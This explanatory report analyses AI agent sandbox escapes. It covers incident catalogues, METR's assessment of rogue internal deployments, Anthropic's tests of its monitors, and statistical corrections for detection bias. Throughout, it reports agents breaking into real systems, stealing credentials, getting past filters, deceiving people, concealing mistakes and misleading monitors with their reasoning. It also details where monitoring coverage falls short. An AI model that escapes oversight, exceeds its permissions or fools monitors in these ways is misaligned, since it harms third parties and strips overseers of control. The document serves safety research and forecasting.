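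Google's Gemini broke into real systems three times during an evaluation by Irregular in May. According to Bouke, the agent stopped each time once it recognised that the target was real, so no one had to catch it. Bouke relies on a statement that Irregular, not Google, published in August.

In late September Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, said at the United Nations that OpenAI agents had broken into a government health data portal in June. Bouke's summary says only that an agent "reached" a government statistics portal, and cites an article in The Record, a cybersecurity news site, about growing doubts that the agent had hacked it. According to Bouke, OpenAI detected the activity in August. In the same week as Albanese's speech, Transluce, a non-profit AI research group, reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a civil rights website of the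 US Department of Education. This is one of the very few stopped attempts on record, and the public learned of it from a third party.

At least six of Bouke's 22 incidents took place in evaluations by one testing company, Irregular. These were Anthropic's four incidents, the Gemini intrusions and one that involved Meta's Muse Spark. OpenAI describes another case at Irregular in which a misconfiguration again gave the model internet access. The model appears to have exploited a basic weakness in a real website, and it found and used credentials to operate the site. Irregular investigated and passed on news of related incidents at other developers. The break-ins had separate victims, but they are not independent evidence of how often sandboxes fail, because the same testing environment was repeatedly at fault. Once someone had found the fault, they also knew where to look for more cases.

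Developers rarely catch an agent while it is escaping. OpenAI did so on 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India. An agent in a training run got past a filter on DNS, the system that computers use to look up internet addresses, and sent queries to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and later paused other work with its most capable models. The agent had already reached the chatbot by then, so this was a brief escape rather than a stopped attempt.

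### Attempts that came to nothing

The two attempts to compile the public cases systematically help show what is missing from the record as a whole, which individual case histories can't do.

Bouke searched for incidents published between January 2025 and 26 September 2026. An event qualified if a language-model agent, acting through tools, "produced or attempted an effect" beyond what its operator had sanctioned. It also needed a primary source, such as a report by the developer, the evaluator or a government body. Press coverage alone was not enough, so the list omits cases described only by victims or journalists. Twenty-two incidents qualified: twelve from evaluations, six from internal tests, three from training or evaluation environments that had reached public services, and one from a system in ordinary use.

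In 20 of the 22 cases on the list, the agent had an effect outside its permitted scope. The other two were experiments designed to keep any effect inside the sandbox. One of these, by the AI safety organisation Palisade Research, tested whether agents resist being shut down. The list therefore contains no case in which a barrier in normal operation held, although such a case would have met the inclusion rule.

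Bouke's explanation is that people write incident reports after something has happened. The reports describe the attempt that worked, but not how many attempts came before it or how many the barrier blocked. When a blocked attempt does appear, it tends to be background to a successful one. For example, OpenAI's technical report on Hugging Face mentions a precursor on 8 May in which an agent tried to get round an obstacle. The attempt failed through the channel the agent intended to use, but an unintended change to another system went through. Outsiders would probably never have heard of the May attempt without the intrusion in July.

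Researchers who log every attempt in a controlled test can count the failures as well as the successes. In one study that Bouke cites, an agent running on one model attempted a prohibited action in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in 3. Incident reports covering only the successes would omit the 20 runs in which the barrier held. That ratio is weak evidence about real systems, because the test designers chose both the temptation and the defences. In another of the studies, agents attempted prohibited actions in 82 per cent of runs and carried them out in 41 per cent.

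Bouke also finds that 19 of the 22 incidents involved an open route to the internet from an environment that was meant to be isolated. This category is broad, so the figure does not show that agents mostly escape through connections someone left open. It includes Hugging Face, where the agents had to exploit a previously unknown software vulnerability, as well as Anthropic's cases, where the connection was open from the start and the agents had no barrier to test.

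The agents seldom ended the escapes themselves. In 13 of the 22 incidents, according to the source, the agent carried on instead of stopping or asking a human, and five sources do not mention stopping. These counts are uncertain, because a second reader who had not seen the first reader's answers agreed with 77 per cent of them on the question of stopping. The audit also has a single author, Bouke, who built it around his own model, which treats an agent's attempt and its effect separately. Most of the incidents in evaluations have no detection date, so the list does not show how quickly people usually notice.

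*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a larger catalogue with the same gap, collects 487 public records from 2022 to 2026. It covers much more than escapes, including attacks on AI systems, security flaws that researchers reported to vendors, and demonstrations. In 390 of the records (80 per cent), the sources lack information on whether the controls worked. Kumar and colleagues warn that this missing information is not evidence that controls were absent, and they left control outcomes out of their statistics. They also note that people seldom report controls that work.

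The registry's closest match to escapes is a group of 38 records in which a generative AI system acted without being provoked by an attacker. In 34 of them, a real person or organisation suffered some consequence. This is probably because people are more likely to notice and write up cases that cause harm, since it is hard to believe that agents which misbehave unprompted cause harm nine times out of ten. Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells security products for agents, which could affect what they collect but would not obviously produce this pattern.

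Most published cases are temporary escapes that somebody found, and very few are attempts that the barrier stopped. This supports only part of the thesis. Anthropic's incidents confirm that escapes can stay hidden for months from both the developer and the victims, but in almost all of the published cases the agent did get out or was never properly contained. To estimate how often a working sandbox holds, a forecaster needs records of the blocked attempts, which are mostly still in the companies' logs.

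## How long an escaped system could stay hidden

Anthropic's earliest known escape, in January 2026, stayed hidden for about seven months, although the agent left plenty of traces. According to Anthropic, the agent found a password in a file on an outsider's machine, used it to gain administrator access, collected more passwords and changed settings to make the system easier to get into. Nobody is known to have linked any of this to an AI agent until August.

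The agent had stopped long before then, when it used up its token budget, the amount of text that the test allowed it to process. It ran for only hours, although the event stayed hidden for months. A finished escape can stay hidden for as long as nobody reads the old logs, but a running agent keeps leaving new traces that give people more chances to find it.

### What an escaped agent leaves behind

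Even a fully successful escaped agent would probably leave traces, because it runs on someone's hardware and reaches other computers through networks that usually keep records. The claim that successful escapes go unseen is more realistic if it means that nobody reads those traces, or that whoever reads them blames something else, than if it means that there are none.

| Trace | Who has it | Whether someone must look for it |
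|---|---|---|
| Computing bill | The owner of the account | Not if the charge is large; a small one can pass for ordinary use |
| Network logs | The developer, the victim, the companies that host them | Yes, or someone must have set an alarm beforehand |
| Use of stolen credentials | The service that accepted the login | Usually, because the login looks like the owner's |
| Effects on third parties | The victims | Not if something visibly breaks; otherwise yes |
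| The agent's transcript | The developer, while the model runs on its servers | Yes, or a monitor must read it |

Of the traces an escaped system might leave, a bill is the most likely to reach someone who isn't looking for one. METR (2026) reported that in March 2026 attackers stole one of its API keys, which are codes that let a program use an AI model at the key owner's expense, and used up a substantial amount of credit. These were outside attackers, not an escaped agent, but an agent running on a stolen key would leave the same trace. How soon the owner noticed would depend on the size of the charge and whether anyone had set a spending limit.

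Someone monitoring network logs can detect even failed attempts. In May, METR observed attackers systematically probing its public systems and, in one case, trying and failing to access internal data.

Stolen credentials are harder to spot because the service receives a valid password. Staff at the start-up Cathedral used AI agents to break into Anthropic's business systems, then reported the results through Anthropic's reward programme for finding security flaws. The agents got in within 12 hours through weaknesses in other companies' software, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged "some" of the activity before Cathedral reported it. This was not an escape, because people directed the agents, but it suggests that even a company with strong defences may detect only part of an intrusion while it is happening.

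Victims may overlook serious effects. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded all the users' email addresses from a real company's system and deleted a user's account. It also found accounts with names like "ctf@example.com". CTF stands for "capture the flag", the type of exercise Claude was doing, and Anthropic suspects that other AI agents had left the accounts. If so, agents had broken in before, and the company apparently had not yet noticed.

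### Copied weights and borrowed accounts

How long an escaped agent could last depends heavily on where its model is running. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with the weights and enough suitable chips can run it. Developers generally keep the weights on separate machines from those where agents execute commands. When an agent breaks out of its sandbox, its model therefore usually keeps running on the developer's servers, and the agent depends on them for every step. This was true in Anthropic's January case, which is why a token budget could end it.

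An agent could also keep running on its developer's own account after its task should have ended. The developer would have the bill, the transcripts and the power to shut the agent down, but would have to find it among a huge amount of legitimate use. Chris Painter, METR's president, told a US Senate subcommittee in September that detailed human supervision is often impossible at the speed and volume of agent activity, so companies rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). METR estimated in October that only about 75 to 94 per cent of OpenAI's internal agent traffic from its stronger models was eligible for monitoring (CNA, *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*).

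When an escaped agent calls a model through a stranger's account, the evidence is split between the stranger, who gets the bill, and the company that serves the model, which has a record of the requests but thinks they come from a customer. Either of them can end the escape by cancelling the account's API key. The agent also stops if the company withdraws the model, unless the agent can switch to another one.

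Copied weights would be much more serious, because the developer would have no transcripts to search and nothing to switch off. Whoever owned the chips the copy ran on would have to find it. But this kind of escape is also the hardest to begin. A leading model's files are very large, so moving them out should show up in network traffic, and developers have strong commercial reasons to guard them. Cathedral's agents got into staff, sales and IT systems at Anthropic but, according to the company, did not reach the weights.

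A developer therefore cannot rule out an escaped copy just by closing the sandbox and stopping the agent. It also has to check the machines that hold the weights and the traffic leaving those machines.

### METR's assessment of four companies

The most direct evidence on whether an agent could stay hidden inside an AI company comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and shared non-public information about how it used and monitored AI internally. METR tested the models between 16 February and 16 March, and also drew on public evidence.

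METR concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but did not have the means to make it highly robust. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), this means the agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation by the company, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

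METR found that agents could complete some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, at least where progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent, all of which hiding requires. The agents also routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish hard tasks or appear to have finished them. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. An agent that breaks rules only to finish a task has little reason to keep running afterwards.

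The evidence on opportunity was mixed. Real monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but their quality varied and they could be disabled or fooled. A METR researcher who spent several weeks inside Anthropic, acting in place of an AI model, managed this with modest effort. However, the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered notes and brainstorming. The most capable models need to reason in writing on hard tasks, so METR concluded that they would find it very hard to fool the monitors.

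METR's finding about robustness concerns agents that a company is actively looking for. It suggests that a search would succeed once it began, but does not show how long a small deployment would last before anyone suspected it and started a search. In July, OpenAI went through its logs only after an agent had tried to break out, and possibly only after Hugging Face had announced the attack.

METR collected its catalogue of 44 incidents for the same report. No agent in these incidents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs. METR grades each case by how far the agent overstepped its limits and how much it deceived people, using four tiers based on the oversight needed to catch or stop it. Some cases came close to what was needed to set up a minimal rogue deployment. But keeping one running against a determined effort to shut it down appeared to be well beyond anything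 the agents had shown they could do.

The cases come from few sources. METR found 18 in its own tests, 21 in Anthropic's published descriptions of its models and 3 in an OpenAI blog post, and companies in the assessment shared 2 anonymously. Nearly half of the cases are therefore in the catalogue because Anthropic was willing to publish them.

METR's caveat that companies may have missed or not reported worse cases was reasonable. Anthropic's January escape, a serious incident, had already happened when METR began its assessment, but Anthropic did not yet know about it.

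The companies also had some influence over what METR could publish. They could redact their own non-public information, and any of them could have left the exercise without public notice, but they could not veto the public report. METR also chose not to make some unflattering claims that it judged neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It stands by its conclusions despite these limits.

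METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026 because it expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. It had apparently not published one by 20 November. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which assesses one company's account of its own risks. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, so their review does not replace a second exercise inside four companies. A forecaster who relies on the spring finding is therefore using a result that METR expected to go out of date.

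### Anthropic's test of its own monitors

METR's confidence in monitoring rests partly on models writing down their reasoning. Anthropic later tested several safeguards on transcripts of the three incidents it had disclosed in July, and one result showed that this reasoning can mislead a monitor.

| Safeguard | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers, which block hacking requests | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it |
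| Auto-mode classifier, which blocks risky actions one by one | Would have denied 66% of actions | Would have denied 55% | Would have denied 7% |
| Offline monitor, which reads transcripts afterwards | Flagged about 1% of actions, so would probably have missed it | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | Would have flagged it, but probably only because the agent mentioned the harm |

The offline monitor is an AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, with a second filter behind it. It is mainly meant to catch catastrophic sabotage, but Anthropic also relies on it to catch unusually reckless behaviour. The monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the agent kept writing that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic removed the agent's reasoning from the transcript, leaving only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent of actions, up from about 1 per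 cent.

Hiding the reasoning from every monitor would not solve the problem. Although reasoning misled the monitor in the other case, the monitor for the internal research model needed it. That monitor raised no flag when it saw only the actions and results. It caught the incident because the agent had realised it was causing harm and had written this in its reasoning.

METR's argument still largely holds for an agent that plans to hide, since the plan would probably appear in its reasoning. The argument is weaker for an agent that convinces itself its actions are harmless, because its reasoning contains no plan to hide. Such an agent could go unnoticed for a long time without any skill at stealth. The two kinds of agent may be hard to separate, since Anthropic's interpretability tests, which examine activity inside the model, weakly suggested that Mythos 5's statements did not always match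 its internal state.

The better results in the table also need caution. The cyber classifiers stopped each run near the start, probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise, so the classifiers would have blocked the test itself. They also flagged more than 40 per cent of each agent's turns when Anthropic scored the actions alone. But Anthropic uses neither these classifiers nor the auto-mode one in cyber evaluations, because they would raise too many flags. The live monitors did well, but Anthropic had recently built them to detect sandbox escapes, and a test on escapes it already knew about is fairly easy. None of these safeguards would help with copied weights running on someone else's machines.

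### Whether a lasting escape becomes visible

One view is that an escaped agent cannot last without resources, and that acquiring them exposes it. It needs computing power, and it may also need money, accounts and replacements for passwords that expire. Such needs arose quickly in the Mythos 5 run. The agent wanted a phone number to register an email address, and it tried other people's payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for one. An agent trying to survive for a year would have to solve many such problems, and each attempt could alert a bank, a cloud provider or a customer.

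The opposing view is that a system could go unnoticed by doing very little. Mythos 5 failed to get money and used a free email service instead. An agent that made a few requests a day on a neglected account might run up a charge too small for anyone to question.

A simple calculation shows why both views can be right. Suppose each owner of an affected system has a 2 per cent chance per month of noticing the agent, independently of the others. The chance that nobody has noticed after *t* months, with *n* owners affected, is

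P = (1 − 0.02)^(n × t).

If each affected owner has an independent 2 per cent chance of discovering the agent each month, an agent affecting one owner has a 78 per cent chance of staying hidden for a year and a 50 per cent chance of staying hidden for about 34 months. With ten owners, it has about a 9 per cent chance of staying hidden for a year and a 50 per cent chance of staying hidden for about three and a half months. The 2 per cent is invented, and the independence is unrealistic because a victim who goes public, as Hugging Face did, prompts others to look. Some owners also never check, so a few quiet escapes could last far longer than the average suggests.

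The evidence suggests that a large escape would not stay hidden for long. METR did not think that agents could hide a sizeable deployment from an investigation, and the Hugging Face attack was discovered within days. It is plausible but unproven that a small escape could stay hidden. Anthropic's cases show that a short intrusion can go unnoticed for months, but the runs themselves were short, so they do not show that an agent can keep running undetected for that long. An agent that does almost nothing would also do little harm unless it later grew.

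Rising capability could weaken the first view, because a better agent might make fewer mistakes when obtaining resources or get more done with what it has. The Indian Express, citing METR's November findings, reports that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as quickly since October 2025 as before. But these benchmarks measure general ability. METR's spring assessment found that agents were strong at engineering but still weak at stealth, and rising scores alone do not show that this gap has closed. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure, which may make any such change harder to detect.

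A quiet agent needs judgement more than raw ability. It has to know which actions would attract attention and avoid them, even when they would help with its task. The agents of 2026 were bad at this restraint, and a model that improved at it could stay hidden longer without more computing power. Many monitors are also AI models, so they can improve too, but the Mythos 5 case shows that a capable monitor can still accept a bad excuse.

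More capable models do not necessarily try to escape more often. In Anthropic's simulated tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to cross the sandbox boundary in 70 per cent of runs and Mythos 5 in 59 per cent, but the newer Opus 5 did so in 15 per cent and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic is cautious about how far these simulations predict real-world behaviour. If the trend is real, escapes could become rarer while the few that still happen become harder to find. A fall in the number of known escapes could result from either change.

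## How uneven detection distorts base rates

If people are more likely to notice a failed escape attempt than a successful one, the success rate among recorded attempts is lower than the true rate. A forecaster can work out how much lower with a few assumptions.

### The odds formula

Count an escape attempt as a success if the agent finished what it escaped to do, whether or not anyone noticed. Suppose that S attempts succeed and F fail, that people detect a fraction *a* of the successes and a fraction *b* of the failures, and that they publish everything they detect. On average, the record then contains S × a successes and F × b failures. The odds of success are the number of successes divided by the number of failures, so

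recorded odds = (S × a) / (F × b) = true odds × (a / b).

In a hypothetical set of 100 escape attempts, 30 succeed, and people detect 5 per cent of the successes and 60 per cent of the failures. On average, the record will contain 1.5 successes and 42 failures, giving an apparent success rate of 3.4 per cent instead of the true 30 per cent. The record omits a little over half of the attempts but understates the success rate almost ninefold.

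Only the ratio of the two detection probabilities affects the recorded success rate. If people detected 0.5 per cent of successes and 6 per cent of failures, the record would be a tenth as long and still show a 3.4 per cent success rate. Collecting more cases in the same way therefore doesn't correct the error. A forecaster who knew the ratio could correct it by multiplying the recorded odds by b / a.

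| Chance of recording a failure, compared with a success | True success rate if the record shows 3.4% |
|---|---|
| One tenth as high | 0.4% |
| Equal | 3.4% |
| 3 times as high | 10% |
| 12 times as high | 30% |
| 50 times as high | 64% |

The first row is a real possibility if "failure" includes attempts that the barrier stopped, because companies rarely publish those. A large ratio in the other direction doesn't require extreme assumptions. If failures have an 80 per cent chance of passing each of the six filters that Mengesha and colleagues describe, and successes have a 60 per cent chance, failures are 5.6 times as likely to be recorded.

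Live monitoring can produce a gap in success rates between detected and undetected attempts even if no agent tries to hide. When a monitor can halt a run, the attempts it catches in time fail as a result, and the successes come from the attempts it misses. Bouke distinguishes this kind of monitor from one that only observes. Hiding improves an agent's chance of escaping if the monitor can stop the run, but otherwise changes only the data.

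Epidemiologists had a similar problem early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when deaths were easier to count than infections. By 6 April 2020, 12.5 per cent of people in Italy with a confirmed infection had died. *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (Manski and Molinari, 2020) calculated that the death rate among everyone infected was at most 8.6 per cent. The disease looked deadlier than it was because mild cases went uncounted. Agents would likewise look more successful at escaping than they are if stopped attempts went uncounted.

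In the catalogue of agent incidents by Kumar and colleagues, a real person or organisation suffered a consequence in 38 per cent of the 487 records, but this share depends heavily on where the records came from. It was 89 per cent (179 of 202) among attacks seen in real use and failures that no attacker provoked, and less than 2 per cent (5 of 285) among security flaws reported to vendors and research demonstrations. If researchers published twice as many demonstrations next year, the overall percentage would fall even if agents behaved the same. Kumar and colleagues therefore say that the figure describes their collection and does not measure the risk of using an agent.

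### When the record shows no successes

In the example with 30 successes, there is about a 21 per cent chance that people detect none of them. A forecaster would then see about 42 failures and no successes, and might conclude that escapes almost never succeed.

Medical researchers commonly interpret a count of zero using the rule of three. If an event has a probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/n, the upper limit of a 95 per cent confidence interval. A drug trial with 300 patients and no cases of liver failure is therefore compatible with a true risk of up to 1 per cent.

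This assumes that the researchers would have noticed any case that occurred. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to analysing the side effects of treatments, advises readers of a zero result to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, and how many patients they studied and for how long. If people detect only a fraction *d* of events, the chance that a trial adds one to the record is p × d, and the upper limit on *p* becomes

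3 / (n × d).

The table applies this to 10,000 invented evaluation runs with no recorded escape.

| Detection probability | Upper limit on the escape rate per run | Escapes in 10,000 runs at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.03% | 3 |
| 20% | 0.15% | 15 |
| 5% | 0.6% | 60 |
| 1% | 3% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 30% | 3,000 |
| 0.03% | 100% | 10,000 |

In the last row, an agent could have escaped in every run and the empty record would still not be surprising. *Missing data as data* makes the same point with burglaries. If 99 per cent of a city's residents report that they were not burgled, burglary must at least be rare, but the same answer from 10 per cent of residents shows much less.

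The 20 per cent row matches a real level of monitoring. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a study of that year's incidents by two Georgetown University researchers, reports that OpenAI's monitors covered 20 per cent of samples in the training runs behind two published cases. In one case, the model wrote itself notes with instructions to conceal its mistakes, and the monitor caught this after six weeks. A monitor that reads a random fifth of the samples has at most a 20 per cent chance of catching something that happens once. If the behaviour occurs in ten samples, the chance of reading at least one of them rises to 89 per cent. Partial monitoring is therefore much better at finding repeated behaviour than one-off events, and a serious escape may happen only once.

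A large *n* can mislead too. The rule requires independent trials, but thousands of runs in one test environment share the same settings. A single setting, such as whether the internet connection is properly closed, may determine whether many agents get out or none do. So ten thousand clean runs in one environment are good evidence about that environment but weak evidence about others.

People would almost certainly notice an open escape, so detection is less of a problem, but the period of observation has been short. With no open escape recorded between the start of 2025 and November 2026, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1.6 a year even with perfect detection. This is the highest rate the data cannot exclude, not an estimate of the actual rate. The same confusion arises in drug regulation. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*,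 regulators' guidance recommends the rule of three for classifying how common some side effects are, which can make a side effect that nobody saw in the trials look more frequent than it is.

### Better monitoring can look like rising danger

Suppose agents escape 50 times every year. A company detects 10 per cent of the escapes in the first year and 40 per cent in the second, after improving its monitors. Its record rises from 5 escapes to 20, although the agents' behaviour has not changed. If the true number had fallen by half to 25 in the second year, the record would still have doubled, from 5 to 10. Recorded escapes equal actual escapes multiplied by the detection rate, so the company cannot tell from the record alone how much each has changed.

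Runway safety is a parallel case with much better data. A runway incursion occurs when an aircraft, vehicle or person is wrongly on the part of an airfield used for landing and take-off. *Airport-level runway-incursion rates normalized by movements* (Kolomiiets, 2026) analysed 27,079 incursions at 565 US airports with control towers. The recorded rate rose from 18.8 per million take-offs and landings in the 2008 fiscal year to 47.5 in 2017, then settled at around 29 after the pandemic. Someone looking only at the first ten years would conclude that runways had become two and a half times as dangerous.

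There was no similar two-and-a-half-fold rise in the most severe incursions, which include narrowly avoided collisions. There were 24 in 2008 and 8 in 2017, but those two years exaggerate the contrast, because the number moved between 6 and 24 over the whole period without a clear trend. This is what one would expect if controllers and pilots had always noticed near-collisions and had started to record more of the minor events.

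Changes in the records explain part of the rise. More than 300 incursions in each of 2016 and 2017 carry unusual type codes, compared with at most 53 in any other year, and Kolomiiets attributes part of the peak to coding. Coding cannot explain most of it, because the 2017 rate would still be about 41 without those events. The recorded rate also jumped by an estimated factor of 2.2 when the US aviation regulator adopted a broader international definition in 2008. Ground surveillance equipment prevents some incursions but also reveals minor ones that nobody would have noticed before. Kolomiiets did not have the data to estimate the equipment's effect and says that reporting bias in the less serious categories cannot be separated from risk. The study therefore shows that a recorded rate can rise without a matching rise in severe events, but not how much of the rise came from better detection.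 Kolomiiets is the study's only author and runs the website that supplied the data, although the underlying files come from the regulator.

Counts of AI incidents have the same weakness and usually lack a figure for how much people use the systems. The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), an AI-generated summary on its site, reports over 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly twice the June figure. OpenAI and Hugging Face made their incident public the same month, which may have made users readier to recognise and report an agent's misbehaviour. Earlier in the year, the news site Common Dreams reported that AI systems were scheming against users "nearly five times as often" as in October, based on a study of complaints that users had posted on X. The rise in complaints could mean that agents had become worse, that more people were using them or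 that more people were posting about them.

*Scheming in the wild* (2026) points out that databases that draw on news reports would miss many technical incidents that hurt nobody, which was a good reason for the study to use X. But switching sources changes which incidents get counted and doesn't make the detection rate constant.

Recorded numbers can also understate a rise in incidents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, notes that companies find more violations when they invest more in detection. It also predicts that news coverage will decline as AI becomes routine, and suggests that this decline outweighs the effect of extra attention in the AI Incident Database. If so, the database's count could stay flat while incidents increase.

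Analysts can correct for some of the unevenness in detection. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) describes a model that divides incidents by a measure of use, adjusts for late reports and uses Google search data to identify spikes in public attention. These adjustments should help with incidents that the public witnesses, but they would do little for escapes inside a developer's network, where detection depends on monitors and log reviews that don't show up in search data. To correct for uneven detection of those escapes, analysts would need the developer to publish the share of its runs it monitored each year.

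Tracking only severe events, the approach the runway data suggest, also works less well for escapes, because a severe escape can go undetected. When two aircraft nearly collide, their crews will notice, but an agent that copies a customer database may alert nobody.

### What a caught escape shows about oversight

The number of escaped agents a company catches is not enough to tell whether its oversight works, although some people treat an announced catch as evidence that it does and others as evidence that it doesn't. A company would catch an average of 4.5 agents a year if 5 escaped and it had a 90 per cent chance of detecting each one, or if 45 escaped and it had a 10 per cent chance.

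| | 90% detected | 10% detected |
|---|---|---|
| 5 escapes | 4.5 caught, 0.5 missed | 0.5 caught, 4.5 missed |
| 45 escapes | 40.5 caught, 4.5 missed | 4.5 caught, 40.5 missed |

A company that catches four or five escapes could have had 5 escapes and excellent detection, or 45 escapes and poor detection. If 5 and 45 are average rates and escapes happen independently, the count is equally likely in both cases, so a forecaster who thought the two cases equally likely beforehand should still think so afterwards. The company has missed almost nothing in the first case and about 40 escapes in the second. It probably didn't have 45 escapes with excellent detection, or 5 with poor detection.

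To tell whether a company's detection is good or poor, a forecaster needs to know how the company caught the escapes. If detection is good, its own monitors should find most cases quickly. If detection is poor, victims or outside researchers will find more of the cases, or they will be found by chance, and many will be found late. A wider search afterwards should turn up few additional escapes if detection was good and many if it was poor.

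The wider search can be very informative if it would find enough of the missed escapes. If it would find half of them, the company should expect to find 0.25 more on average under good detection and about 20 under poor detection. The chance of finding none is then 78 per cent under good detection and practically zero under poor detection. If the search would find only 1 per cent of the missed escapes, those chances are 99.5 and 67 per cent, so finding none would hardly help the company tell good detection from poor.

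The 2026 disclosures can reasonably be seen as reassuring. Hugging Face stopped the largest known intrusion within days. Anthropic's wider search of 481 million transcripts found no further incidents of similar severity. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that, according to OpenAI, its current monitor would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. In the UK institute's test, a maintainer of the targeted software project refused to accept an agent's malicious code, and a member of the public who ran the code used a sandbox. On this reading, several layers of defence were working, and companies learned from the cases before anything worse happened.

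The same incidents also support a more alarming reading. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, an OpenAI team had noticed problematic behaviour in late May, but the company did not respond adequately. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage, and OpenAI rebuilt the affected service, which erased the agents' message board. Four days later, agents had set it up again. Hugging Face also nearly missed the attack, because its security system connected the first signals but did not rate them as critical or call the team on duty. The people who stopped the UK agents had no part in the test, so their refusal is weak evidence about the testers' own oversight.

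Transluce examined public records and moved the earliest known activity of this kind from May 2026 back to March, and possibly to November 2025. The records also include three episodes in May and June in which agents probed data providers' websites for weaknesses when they could not download the data normally. None of these probes succeeded, so outsiders had found failures that were missing from the known history. At Hugging Face, a first automated scan found only a quarter of the stolen passwords and keys that a more careful reconstruction later recovered.

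The alarming reading has more support when it comes to live detection. Nobody caught any of Anthropic's four incidents as they happened. Bouke dates the disputed Australian case at OpenAI to 18 June and the company's detection of it to 11 August, almost eight weeks later. These delays fit a 10 per cent detection rate better than a 90 per cent one, at least for evaluations without live monitors. They don't establish whether dozens of serious escapes remain undiscovered. Anthropic's search suggests that its own logs do not contain many, while OpenAI has not finished its review. Both companies have also added monitors since the summer, so the detection rate for escapes in 2027 may be considerably higher.

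### Bounds when the detection rate is unknown

All these corrections use detection probabilities that nobody has measured well. A forecaster could guess them, but the result would then depend on the guesses. The economist Charles Manski developed an alternative called partial identification, which uses the data and a few defensible assumptions to rule out some values and reports the range that remains. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) lists it among the methods that researchers could apply to databases of AI incidents.

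Manski and Molinari estimated how many people had caught COVID-19 when hardly anyone had been tested. In Illinois, about 0.5 per cent of the population had been tested by 6 April 2020. Without assumptions about the other 99.5 per cent, anywhere from none to all of them could have been infected, so the possible infection rates spanned at least 99.5 percentage points. Manski and Molinari then assumed that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested people, because doctors mostly tested those with symptoms or close contact with a case. This narrowed the range to between 0.1 and 51.7 per cent. The lower limit came easily from the confirmed cases, but the upper limit was harder to establish.

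The same steps work for escapes. Suppose a developer has carried out a million runs, reviewed 200,000 of them and found escapes in 20.

- With no assumption about the other 800,000 runs, the number of runs with an escape lies between 20 and 800,020.
- If reviewers picked the most suspicious runs, the rest should have no higher an escape rate than the reviewed ones, which was 1 in 10,000. The range shrinks to between 20 and 100.
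- If the unreviewed runs were the riskier ones, the assumption reverses. There were then at least 100 runs with an escape, and the upper limit is again 800,020.

The third case is realistic because Anthropic's live monitoring did not cover the cyber evaluations in which its agents broke into real systems. A forecaster who assumed that unmonitored runs were safer would have been wrong.

Reviewers can also miss escapes in the runs they do read. If up to 1 in 1,000 cleared runs contained an escape, the upper limit in the second case would rise from 100 to about 1,100. Similarly, much of the 51.7 per cent limit in Illinois came from allowing that up to 40 per cent of negative test results might be wrong. A small error rate matters far more for escapes because they are much rarer than infections were.

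Even an assumption about direction alone can be useful. A later paper, *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020), restricted only the direction in which testing was selective and the accuracy of the tests. Its bounds were tight enough to rule out the claim, still debated at the time, that COVID-19 was no deadlier than flu. For AI escapes, even the direction is disputed, because there are reasons to think that people miss both lasting escapes and stopped attempts.

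Kumar and colleagues calculated bounds of this kind for part of their catalogue. They judged that an agent had acted in 380 records, but its role was debatable in 65 of these and in 48 of the remaining records. The share with real harm is 33 per cent under their own labels, but ranges from 27 to 42 per cent depending on how those 113 records are classified. This range does not account for incidents that never reached them.

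A forecaster can treat the success rate in the same way. Suppose 3.4 per cent of recorded attempts succeeded, and the forecaster is confident only that failures are between 1 and 20 times as likely as successes to be recorded. The true rate then lies between 3.4 and 42 per cent. If failures might instead be only a tenth as likely to be recorded, the lower end falls to 0.4 per cent. Evidence about which kinds of attempt people miss would narrow that range, but adding more cases to the same record would not.

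## Estimating how many escapes were missed

The most direct way to find overlooked escapes is to search the logs of past runs. Anthropic has done this twice, and the second search covered about 3,400 times as many transcripts as the first.

### Searching the logs

Anthropic first searched 141,006 cyber evaluation runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents across six runs but missed the batch of transcripts that contained a fourth.

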